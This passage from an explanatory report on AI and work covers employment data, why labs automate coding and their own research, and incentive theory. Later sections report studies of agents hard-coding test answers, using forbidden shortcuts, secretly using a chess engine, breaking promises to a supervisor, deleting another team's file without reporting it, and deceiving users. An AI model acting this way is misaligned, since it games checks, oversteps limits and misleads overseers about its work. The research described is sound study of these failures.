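The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published a more reassuring result in July 2026. In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) compared 38 occupations that scored highest in the Microsoft study of Copilot conversations with 35 that scored lowest. Between 2019 and 2024, employment grew by 4.05 percent, or about 336,000 jobs, in the high-scoring group and fell by about 1.3 percent in the low-scoring group.

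This is compatible with the results for young workers, because Broady and colleagues did not separate workers by age, and their data end in 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. Their comparison also starts in 2019, so it includes the pandemic, which hit many low-scoring physical jobs hard. Employment in the high-scoring group had already fallen slightly between 2023 and 2024.

The total also hides large differences. All the occupations in this table have similar scores, between 0.35 and 0.45.

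| Occupation | Employment, 2019–24 | Average pay, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −51% | +22% |
| Statistical assistants | −40% | +7% |
| Proofreaders | −33% | +22% |
| Customer service representatives | −7% | +22% |
| Writers and authors | +4% | +16% |
| Management analysts | +26% | +20% |
| Personal financial advisers | +29% | +34% |

The occupations that shrank mostly involve following scripts or fixed rules, while the ones that grew involve more judgement and usually pay better. Proofreaders and statistical assistants also score among the highest on the RL Feasibility Index, which rates how easily a model could learn a job's tasks through practice. On this evidence, how easily a job's work can be checked predicts job losses much better than how well the job pays.

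However, language models cannot have caused most of these changes, because few employers had useful ones before 2023. Older software had been reducing clerical employment for decades, and telemarketing faces other problems, such as call blocking. The comparison suggests which jobs are easy to automate by any method, but it does not isolate the effect of AI.

### Call centres

Customer service is a more direct test because companies have been selling AI to do this work. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that call center employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who left call center jobs took other jobs in customer service, sales or office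 work, usually for less pay.

The Philippines, one of the largest suppliers of call centre work, seems to be an exception. Its industry association says contact centres and related firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, as The Straits Times reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). The association represents the employers and also counts other outsourced office work, so its figure is not strictly comparable with Revelio's. Revelio estimates employment largely from online professional profiles, which may cover call centre workers poorly in some countries.

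Both figures can still be right. A company in a rich country may replace some of its representatives with a chatbot and move the remaining calls abroad. Global employment would then fall while the Philippines gained jobs.

Lower pay also weakens the case for automation. In the earlier table, a ten-minute enquiry cost $3.73 with a US representative and $2.31 with AI. Suppose a Philippine representative costs a third as much as the US one, or $1.24. The cost with AI would also fall, to about $1.56, because the people who redo its failed enquiries would be paid less, but a Philippine call centre would still spend more with AI than with its own staff.

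This example changes only the wage and keeps the work the same, so it shows how pay can affect which countries automate first, even when it is a poor guide to which occupations are automated first. The evidence from Revelio is consistent with this. But rich countries also got chatbots earlier and have more customers who speak the languages that models handle best, so wages may not be the main reason the decline started in rich countries.

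### Why wages can rise while jobs disappear

The earlier example of the accounting clerk illustrates a theory from David Autor and Neil Thompson's *Expertise* (2025). Losing routine tasks makes an occupation harder to enter, so wages rise and employment falls, while losing expert tasks has the opposite effects.

Automating a single task can have opposite effects on different occupations. Basic bookkeeping is simple work for an accountant but may be the hardest thing a shop assistant does, so automating it could raise the accountant's pay and lower the shop assistant's. Autor and Thompson tested the theory on four decades of US data. Wages rose and employment fell in occupations that had lost their less expert tasks, and the reverse happened in occupations that had lost their more expert ones.

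Anthropic applied a simplified version of this idea in its January 2026 report, asking what would remain of each job without the tasks that people already bring to Claude. In most occupations, the remaining work needed less education. Travel agents, for example, would stop planning complicated trips but still sell tickets and handle payments. But property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations. Anthropic assumed that a task disappears from a job once Claude can help with it, which overstates the change in jobs where people still check the output.

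For customer service, the theory predicts fewer representatives with better pay if chatbots take only the simple questions. Employment has fallen, but the 22 percent pay rise in the Chicago Fed data roughly matched the rise in US consumer prices, so there is no sign yet of higher real pay. For software development, the prediction depends on which tasks AI takes over. If writing code is the expert part of the job, AI will let more people do it, and pay should fall. If AI mainly takes over the simple fixes that beginners used to do, employers will want fewer beginners and may pay experienced developers more. The decline in jobs for young developers fits the second case better, but employers often cut junior hiring first for other reasons too.

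The wage bill, or total pay in an occupation, is also a poor measure of how much AI has changed a job when wages and employment move in opposite directions. If pay per worker fell by 20 percent and the number of workers rose by 30 percent, the wage bill would grow by only 4 percent, hiding both changes.

### Whether pay or easy checking predicts better

So far, how easily work can be checked has predicted both AI use and job losses better than hourly pay has. Managers earn more on average than computing staff, but AI is used far less for management tasks, and businesses send Claude about three times as much office work as management work. Employment has fallen among young people whose jobs involve applying written knowledge and in clerical occupations with clear rules, while several better-paid occupations that depend on judgement have grown.

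Clerical occupations score almost as high as computing on the RL Feasibility Index and employ far more people, yet computing tasks outnumbered office tasks more than three to one in the API. Easy checking therefore cannot fully explain the difference. Programmers' higher pay, their enthusiasm for new tools and their already digital files may also contribute.

These causes are hard to separate in the data because nearly all of them apply to programming. Excluding computing occupations helps a little. The gap for young workers persists without them, so software jobs alone do not explain it. But the remaining occupations still differ in pay, education and how much of their work happens on a screen.

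Payroll clerks would make a better test, because their work is easy to check but their total wage bill is small. Researchers could compare them with another clerical occupation that has similar pay and equally clear rules but many more workers. The larger occupation should lose work first if market size decides what gets automated, but the two should decline together if easy checking is enough, since the same general model can learn both. Researchers could probably make this comparison with existing data, because the ADP records cover more than 730 occupations and the Stanford lab already publishes separate trends for software developers, customer service representatives and home health aides.

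## Why labs automate programming and their own research early

A lab has nearly every reason to automate programming. US employers pay software developers about $250 billion a year, twice what they pay customer service representatives. Tests let the lab score code cheaply during training, and customers can run similar tests on the finished program. Because programming has both high total pay and easy checking, it can't show which matters more.

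Programmers also keep unusually complete records. Most teams use version control, software that stores every change to a program along with its author, its date and usually a note on its purpose. A lab can restore a program to its state before someone fixed a bug and use fixing that bug as a practice task for a model. A payroll office keeps years of finished payrolls, but they contain people's pay and bank details and seldom show how a clerk found a mistake.

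Labs are also expert users of programming tools. When a coding agent makes a bad change at a lab, the engineer who notices can usually tell what went wrong and may know the people training the next model. By contrast, the lab learns of an agent's payroll mistake only if a customer reports it, and may have to pay a specialist to explain the error. A lab also owns the records of its own engineers' work and, as the newsletter The Rundown AI points out, can use a new model internally before anyone outside can.

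### What faster research is worth

Wage savings are a poor measure of the value of automating AI research. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers who each cost $1 million a year. A model that took over a fifth of their work would save at most $200 million a year, about as much as a lab would earn from payroll work in the earlier table.

Faster research can be worth far more than that. Models less than six months old brought in over 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $4.5 billion a month. If slow research delayed a new model by one month and customers moved a tenth of that spending to a rival, the lab would lose $450 million, enough to pay the 1,000 researchers for more than five months. The tenth is a guess, but even a much smaller loss would matter. A lab that finishes a better model early can also use it to start on the next one.

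Anthropic has told investors something similar. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company's core plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic also warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Companies tend to list many risks in a prospectus because shareholders may sue over any they leave out, so the warning is not a forecast.

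Anthropic's secrecy is better evidence of how much it values research speed. Anthropic gave METR, which evaluates AI models, access to internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

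The risk of falling behind also makes it hard for one lab to slow down alone. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI published its evidence of faster research at the same time. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry.

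### How much of the work AI does

Claude now writes 90 percent of its own code, according to *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article on the prospectus in the French trade publication LeMagIT. How impressive that is depends on what counts as a contribution. If Claude writes five changes of 180 lines each and engineers write five of 20 lines each, Claude has written 90 percent of the lines but only half of the changes. If an engineer plans a change, rejects two drafts and accepts the third, all of its lines still count as Claude's.

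When Claude writes a high share of the code, research doesn't speed up by the same proportion. If writing code takes 40 percent of an engineer's time and Claude does nine-tenths of it instantly, the remaining work still takes 64 percent of the original time. The engineer then works about 1.6 times as fast, or less if they have to review Claude's code.

OpenAI has published more detail about what its agents do, first in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and then in a November follow-up with the same main title. The table combines the measurements from both.

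| Measure at OpenAI | Earlier | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2–4 hours that agents completed unaided | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Tasks of 4–8 hours that agents completed unaided | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| The same for a researcher at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 |

The hours are estimates of how long a person would need. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the higher success rates don't measure only how much the models improved. Spending can rise simply because researchers switch to a more expensive model.

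Even so, OpenAI is using far more AI per researcher than most employers would pay for. At list prices, the median researcher's use would cost $2,400 a day, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, which is four times the average US developer's pay. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices, but if it could have sold the same computing to customers, it gave up roughly that much revenue.

Agents also now work more hours than people do in OpenAI's research organisation. By mid-August, it was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour, whereas before June the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. An hour of agent time isn't necessarily worth an hour of a researcher's, since an agent may spend it on an approach that fails. Researchers are asking for less help, which is a better sign that the agents' work is useful. Several teams that held sessions to troubleshoot colleagues'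 experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them.

OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing or 40 percent of its staff, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Taken literally, the staffing answer means that six people with agents would be worth as much as ten without them. But the choice was hypothetical, and programmers in METR's earlier trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. In a May 2026 review, METR found that a similar staff survey at Anthropic provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

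METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The estimate doesn't rely on asking staff how much faster they feel. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase.

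The estimate relies on an index of model capabilities and on models that Anthropic hasn't released. The public models alone could also fit a single jump in spring 2026 with no lasting change in pace. Labs' computing power has grown at the same time, which makes other causes hard to rule out. Still, the estimate and OpenAI's figures together suggest that AI now does much more for researchers than save them some typing.

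### Whether success follows ease of checking

AI agents succeed far more often at some kinds of research work than at others. Between August and October, OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided at an estimated 79 percent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

Ease of checking does not fully explain these results. Agents did worse on code for serving models than on finding problems in training runs, even though the serving code is easier to check. An engineer can quickly time it and compare its outputs with those of the old version, while a problem that an agent missed in a training run may not show up until much later. The difference in results probably has more to do with difficulty. Code for serving models has to coordinate many chips at once, and a small mistake can make it slow or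 wrong. Many problems in a training run are easier to spot because they appear as a sudden change in a recorded number.

The 79 percent may overstate the agents' ability. If nothing is wrong in 75 out of 100 checks, an agent that always reports no problem will be right 75 times. The 25 percent success rate on coding tasks may understate what they can do, because OpenAI counted only tasks that agents completed without human help. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the agents as failing the other 75 percent, but that includes any task an agent finished after one hint.

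This kind of help is common on long tasks. In OpenAI's September data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Ease of checking better explains the gap between programming and judgement. METR released new test results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But the length of the tasks that models could complete kept growing exponentially, and a program can check many of those tasks.

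OpenAI divided research work in a similar way for its September report, sorting its agents' output using a list of tasks that Epoch AI had proposed. Epoch AI proposed the list because O*NET's descriptions of an AI engineer's work are too broad to show which parts machines have taken over. It has six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agent use grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning still made up a tiny share of the agents' output.

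That share could be small even if the models plan well, because planning takes fewer words than code and researchers may want to do it themselves. But METR's results suggest that they have good reason to. Training models to plan is also hard, because testing one research direction may take months of computing.

### The case for ordinary work

Some researchers doubt that most of AI's economic value will come from automating research. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports that US labour productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022, and that research and development accounted for about a fifth of that growth, or 0.4 percentage points. Giving each worker more capital, such as machines and buildings, accounted for about half. The United States also spends around 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour.

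Most of the benefit from research goes to people other than the company that paid for it, which weakens the company's reason to automate research. Research jobs also involve more than reasoning. Of 14 tasks that O*NET lists for medical scientists, Epoch AI judged that only six require reasoning alone, including just one of the five most important. By the time AI can do the whole job, it should be able to do most ordinary jobs too. Epoch AI therefore expects labs to profit more from agents that can browse the web, use commercial software and do standard office work.

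Much of this applies less to AI research than to research in general. AI researchers work almost entirely on computers, so a model doesn't have to handle tissue samples. A lab can keep its discoveries secret for a time and sell better models before rivals catch up, so it captures more of the benefit than most companies would. Mistakes also do less harm than in payroll or medicine. If 99 out of 100 experiments fail, the lab has wasted some computing, but it can use the one that worked in every later model. In the delegation rule, the harm from a missed error (h) is usually small if researchers test an idea again before relying on it.

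Epoch AI's article also argues that AI research will run short of experiments. More or better researchers can suggest more ideas, but a lab needs computing to find out which ones work. The strength of this limit depends on how easily thinking can substitute for experiments. One way to express it is

progress = (½ × E^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

E is research effort, C is computing for experiments, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. Both E and C start at 1. The article mentions an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. With σ at 0.7 and computing fixed, ten times the effort makes progress only about 2.4 times as fast, and even unlimited effort makes it only about five times as fast. If σ were 1 or more, additional effort could speed up progress without limit.

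Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research. But OpenAI's experience in August shows how much its researchers value computing power. When new security rules cut the computing power for experiments on its Astra-class models by 59 percent in a week, researchers switched to other models, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop.

METR's results have weakened one part of the argument, Epoch AI's 2025 observation that programming tools had not dramatically accelerated research. If Anthropic's models are now improving twice as fast, mostly because of AI, that observation no longer holds for AI research. But a doubling is compatible with a fivefold limit on the speedup. METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, though Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this finding.

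The two sides are partly answering different questions. Epoch AI's article is about where most of the value will eventually come from, and it may well be right that the answer is ordinary work. A lab can agree and still automate its own research first, because better research is how it gets models that can do ordinary work. Anthropic's $40 trillion estimate of the market for knowledge work is therefore consistent with its plan to automate its own research.

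### Whether demand for software will run out

Labs may eventually automate more programming than customers want to buy. *How much more software do we really need?* (2026), an essay on the economics blog Noahpinion, describes companies that told employees to use coding agents as much as possible without knowing what this would produce. One entrepreneur ordered staff to spend as much on tokens as they earned in salary. Meta briefly ranked its employees by how many tokens they used.

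The essay cites data that the startup EntelligenceAI collected on more than 2,000 companies. Only 18 percent of the companies' token spending went into coding products that reached users. Jellyfish, another company that tracks AI use, found that each additional token produced less and less finished software. Uber's chief operating officer said it was hard to connect heavier AI use with more useful features for customers.

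The 18 percent figure can't show whether agents are more wasteful than human programmers without knowing how much of the programmers' pay also goes on drafts, tests and internal tools that never reach a user. Even so, some buyers had already reacted. The essay reports that Microsoft was cancelling Claude Code licences and that Salesforce was changing its targets to reward output instead of AI use.

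Lower prices increase total spending on software only if people buy enough more of it. If a company orders ten programs a year at $100,000 each and coding agents cut the price to $20,000, it must order 50 a year to spend as much as before. A large social network may have few features left to add that would bring in more users or advertising. The essay suggests that this part of the software industry may be mature, like steelmaking, and that growth is more likely to come from new kinds of software.

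So far, demand for software hasn't run out. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $45 billion when the essay appeared and an estimated $80 billion by the end of October, although not all of that came from coding. If demand for software did weaken, labs would have more reason to move on to other office work, but they would still have reason to improve their coding agents for use in their own research. A lab's demand for experiments depends on its computing power and the competition, and very little on demand for apps.

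### How cheaper programming affects other occupations

Coding agents can lower the cost of automating other work, because building training environments and connecting models to employers' systems is largely programming.

These costs are part of F in the profit formula. Under the earlier table's assumptions, a lab can recover a fixed cost of $500 million over five years only if an occupation's US wage bill is at least about $6.7 billion. If coding agents halved the fixed cost, that minimum would fall to about $3.3 billion. The yearly profit from payroll work would rise from about $37 million to $87 million, while the profit from developers' work would rise by barely 1 percent. Cheaper programming therefore matters most for small occupations that previously offered labs little or no profit.

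Fixed costs may fall by much less than half. In the earlier estimate, preparing a model for an occupation with 10,000 practice tasks cost $44 million, of which $24 million was computing. Coding agents don't make computing cheaper, and much of the other $20 million pays for experts' knowledge of the work. The larger savings would probably come from integration. For example, an agent could read the documentation for an old payroll program and write the connection to it, which an employer would otherwise pay a consultant to do.

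Cheaper programming should also lead companies to use AI for more of the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues classed as exposed to it. Some of those tasks depended on additional software, and coding agents can now write some of that software. A company no longer has to wait for a supplier to decide that its particular need is worth a product.

No matter how cheap programming became, some obstacles to automation would remain, such as a retailer's unwritten refund policy or the years it takes to tell whether an acquisition succeeded. Payroll has few such obstacles, so better coding agents would bring its automation forward more than that of the other three occupations.

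## When the measured result differs from good work

A support bot can close a case without solving the customer's problem, and a coding agent can pass every test with a program that is hard to maintain. In both cases, the available measure covers only part of the job. Economists studied this problem in human workers long before labs began training models on automatic scores.

### A worker with one measured duty

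Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the standard model in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In its simplest version, a worker has two duties, and the employer can measure the results of only one. For a customer service representative, the measured duty might be closing cases and the unmeasured one giving customers answers that really help. The model makes four assumptions:

- Pay is a fixed salary plus a bonus in proportion to the measured result.
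- The worker puts some effort into both duties even without a bonus.
- The duties compete, so effort on one makes effort on the other more tiring.
- The measure is partly luck and the worker dislikes risk, so a large bonus costs the employer extra.

Let x be the effort spent closing cases, y the effort spent on good answers, and b the bonus per unit of x. As an example, suppose the worker's personal cost of effort is

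½x² + ½y² + ½xy − 6(x + y)

The last term is the satisfaction of doing some work. The worker chooses x and y to maximize the bonus minus this cost, which gives x = 4 + (4/3)b and y = 4 − (2/3)b. Suppose also that the work is worth x × y to the employer, so neither duty is useful without the other.

| Bonus (b) | Effort on closing cases | Effort on good answers | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
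| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 4.5 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps, because the worker does more in total. Larger bonuses draw so much effort away from good answers that the employer would do better paying no bonus. An employer who looked only at closed cases would see them triple from the top row to the bottom and conclude that the biggest bonus worked best.

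Holmström and Milgrom also consider an extreme case in which the worker doesn't care how they divide their effort between two duties. Even a tiny bonus then moves all their effort to the measured duty. If the other duty is essential, the best bonus is zero, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. This helps explain why so many employers pay fixed salaries, and why paying teachers by their pupils' test scores is controversial.

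Employers can also split the job, giving the measured duty to one person who is paid a strong bonus and the unmeasured duty to another who is paid a salary. A company does something similar when it pays an AI seller per resolved case and keeps salaried representatives for difficult customers. But it can't fully separate the two duties, because closing a case and giving a good answer happen in the same conversation.

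### How far training resembles a bonus

In reinforcement learning, a score influences a model much as a bonus influences a worker. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a test environment where an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed its task. The agent therefore earns a reward for completing the task even when a person would have wanted it to stop.

A model in training differs from a worker on a bonus in other ways. A model doesn't get tired, so practice on the measured duty need not take away from the unmeasured one, although the two can compete when the length of an attempt is limited. A worker can go back to the old way of working when the bonus ends, but training changes the model itself, so it keeps its habits even when it works for customers who have no scoring rule.

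Training can also change how much effort a model puts in without the model choosing to. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes training as a selection process, in which patterns of thinking spread if they lead to behaviour that training reinforces. The outcome also depends on how likely each pattern was at the start.

An unmeasured habit can therefore spread just because it tends to occur in successful attempts. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait's average changes under selection. In the paper's tests on language models, the equation's estimates closely matched the observed changes.

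Suppose a coding agent makes 100 attempts at a task and in 20 of them leaves out a warning about a known problem. Of those 20 attempts, 12 pass the tests, and of the other 80, 32 pass. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average score is 0.44. Attempts without the warning average 0.16 above that, and attempts with it average 0.04 below. Training will therefore make the agent leave out warnings more often, even though warnings aren't part of the scoring rule. If attempts with a warning had passed more often, the same process would have made warnings more common at no extra cost to the lab.

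Measuring only part of a job can make the unmeasured part better or worse. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, a bonus for one duty increases effort on the other when the duties make each other easier.

### Code that passes its tests

Programming gives the clearest evidence that a score can differ from the quality of the work. In August 2025, METR reported on a test in which an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' tests in 38 percent of cases, but none of the code METR reviewed was ready to use as it stood. Common faults were missing documentation, too few new tests and untidy code.

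METR published a larger review in March 2026, in which maintainers of some of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, read changes written by AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the test. METR's estimate accounts for maintainers rejecting some human work too.

Both reviews used older models, and newer ones may write tidier code. He et al. found no rise in reversed code changes at the company that set out to double its programmers' output. But programmers can live with clumsy code for years without reversing it, so that result doesn't rule out a decline in quality.

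### How often agents cheat

Some agents get a good score by cheating. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes cheating that is now routine, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program or playing down problems in a report.

The security startup Gray Swan compared 20 models in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. The scenarios come from 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

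| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counts three kinds of behaviour as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The task measured whether the agent freed space, but not whether it left other teams' work alone.

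OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest cheating rates, while Google's models in the table range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent. All three labs train on automatic scores, so this kind of training doesn't make cheating unavoidable.

Twenty-five scenarios are too few to show how often agents cheat at work in general. An average also doesn't show where the cheating happens, since a rate of 4 percent could mean occasional cheating across all the scenarios or cheating in every run of one. Gray Swan keeps its tasks private so that labs can't train on them, but this makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether each reported case was really cheating.

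It can be difficult to judge whether a measured result reflects good work. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra had to show its chess ability against a strong program. Astra secretly used a chess engine in all 20 attempts. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that ruled out using an engine, Astra used one in none of five attempts. Much of the cheating may have come from an unclear instruction, though an honest player would still have mentioned the engine.

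Britain's AI Security Institute also found cheating when it tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five used forbidden shortcuts, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When testers asked about the shortcuts afterwards, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. The institute used an automated monitor to find the cheating. The monitor may miss some cases, so the institute treats its figures as lower bounds.

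Researchers don't fully understand why some models cheat so much more than others. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes that models often learned to exploit without being told to. But EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, reports that reinforcement learning produced less cheating than expected. The researchers suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used don't readily carry a cheat over from one problem to another. When they trained models on examples of cheating, the GPT-OSS family carried cheats over much more than Qwen 3 did.

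### Models that follow their grader

A model may learn a general strategy of working out what its grader (the program or model that scores it) rewards and then doing it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking and distinguish it from reward hacking. A model that skips difficult tests out of habit is reward hacking without considering the grader, while a reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it believes that good behaviour scores highly.

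Reward-seeking is hard to detect because an honest model and a reward-seeking one act alike when the grader rewards honesty. Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles, memos and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

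Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, on a task that was impossible to finish without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives results for two stages in the training of OpenAI's o3 model:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
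|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Before learning anything from the invented documents, the late version broke the promise about as often as the copy in the 87 percent case, so by default it behaved roughly as if only finishing counted.

The researchers found a similar trend in coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. During training, the model increasingly chose the style it believed the grader preferred over the one it believed users or developers wanted. A model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat was also more sensitive to the grader than the original, with an average gap of 86 points instead of 33.

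These results come from unfinished versions of an older model, before any safety training, and may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports no such effect when the same method was tried on Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect may appear only when labs train a model much harder or on more varied tasks.

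*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay with a simple mathematical model, considers one possible pressure and hypothesizes that training on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely.

If a lab spreads 100,000 practice attempts over 10 environments, the model gets 10,000 attempts at each, which is plenty to learn the skills specific to that environment. If the lab spreads them over 1,000 environments, the model gets only 100 attempts at each. A skill that is useful in just one environment then gets little practice, but the habit of working out what the grader rewards can help in all 100,000 attempts. In the essay's model, enough variety in environments can make this reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare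 at the start.

Careful reading and clear reasoning also help in every environment, so variety should favour good general habits too. The hypothesis still matters for the order of automation, because a lab's training gets more varied as it automates more occupations. A lab that moves from programming into payroll, law and customer service needs practice tasks from all of them.

### Whether judgement falls behind

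If labs improve models fastest on work that is easy to score, models' checkable skills may keep improving faster than their judgement, the ability to decide well when nobody can easily confirm the right answer. Some researchers worry about this most for AI safety research, because they hope AI will do much of it.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes three kinds of research, which are work that tries to improve a number, ordinary experiments, and conceptual work, the hardest to evaluate. For example, a model could learn to build better detectors of cheating because a lab can plant cheats and count how many the detector finds. It is much harder to score an argument about whether the planted cheats resemble what a more capable model would do. A reward-seeking model might also give the answer it expects the grader to like, which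 could mean telling safety researchers that all is well.

AI could speed up research that makes models more capable much more than it speeds up safety research. Suppose AI makes checkable work twice as fast every year but speeds up judgement by only 20 percent a year. After three years, checkable work is 8 times as fast and judgement about 1.7 times. A project to make models more capable that started with four-fifths of its time in checkable work and one-fifth in judgement would then go about 4.6 times as fast. A safety project with those shares reversed would go only about twice as fast. The rates and shares are invented, and a lot of safety research is ordinary programming, so the real difference could be much smaller.

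In METR's November 2026 tests, models completed longer tasks but designed no evaluations that METR found useful. In Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work, no model met the standard of an employee. Both findings are consistent with the worry that measured results can differ from the quality of the work.

The Remote Labor Index is strong evidence against the simplest form of the argument. Human evaluators judge its freelance projects, yet the best score rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in thirteen months, so progress has been fast even without automatic scoring. This may be partly because skills learned on checkable work carry over to these projects. Labs can also pay experts to write rubrics.

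However, those evaluators nearly always agreed with each other. People can usually tell whether a finished building plan meets the brief, but they agree much less about whether a philosophical argument is sound or a research direction is worth a year's work. The evidence so far suggests that judgement lags most where experts disagree or the outcome takes years to appear. Safety research and running a company both include some work of this kind.

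### Finding and correcting the failures

Labs can reasonably answer much of this criticism by pointing out that failures are easiest to find and correct in work that is easy to check. A lab can rerun a suspicious program, read the agent's log and compare thousands of attempts, but it can't do any of this with a chief executive's decision to acquire a company.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 incidents in which an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived someone, and 5 in which an agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident on the list.

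Once a lab has found a bad habit, it can change the scoring rule. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how quickly a behaviour spreads during training:

change per batch = k × π × A

Here π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, A is how far those attempts score above the average, and k is a constant that depends on the training method. For the missing warnings, π is 0.2 and A is +0.16, so the behaviour spreads. If the lab takes half a point off every attempt without a warning, A becomes −0.24 and the behaviour fades. The report found that changes to the scoring rule accurately predicted how far misbehaviour fell. An equation based on the same idea, fitted to a single training run, predicted gains in score across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

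Customers give labs a reason to make these corrections. In the earlier example of a two-hour task, delegation saved an employer $73 when checking cost $20. If the employer learns that the model cheats and responds by spending an hour checking its work, at a cost of $60, the saving falls to $33. A rival could then win the customer with a model that is more honest but no more capable. Anthropic's customers move quickly to new models, so a lab that ignores cheating could lose sales within months. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell coding agents to large companies, and their models' low cheating rates are consistent with this pressure, though the two labs may have other reasons to prevent cheating.

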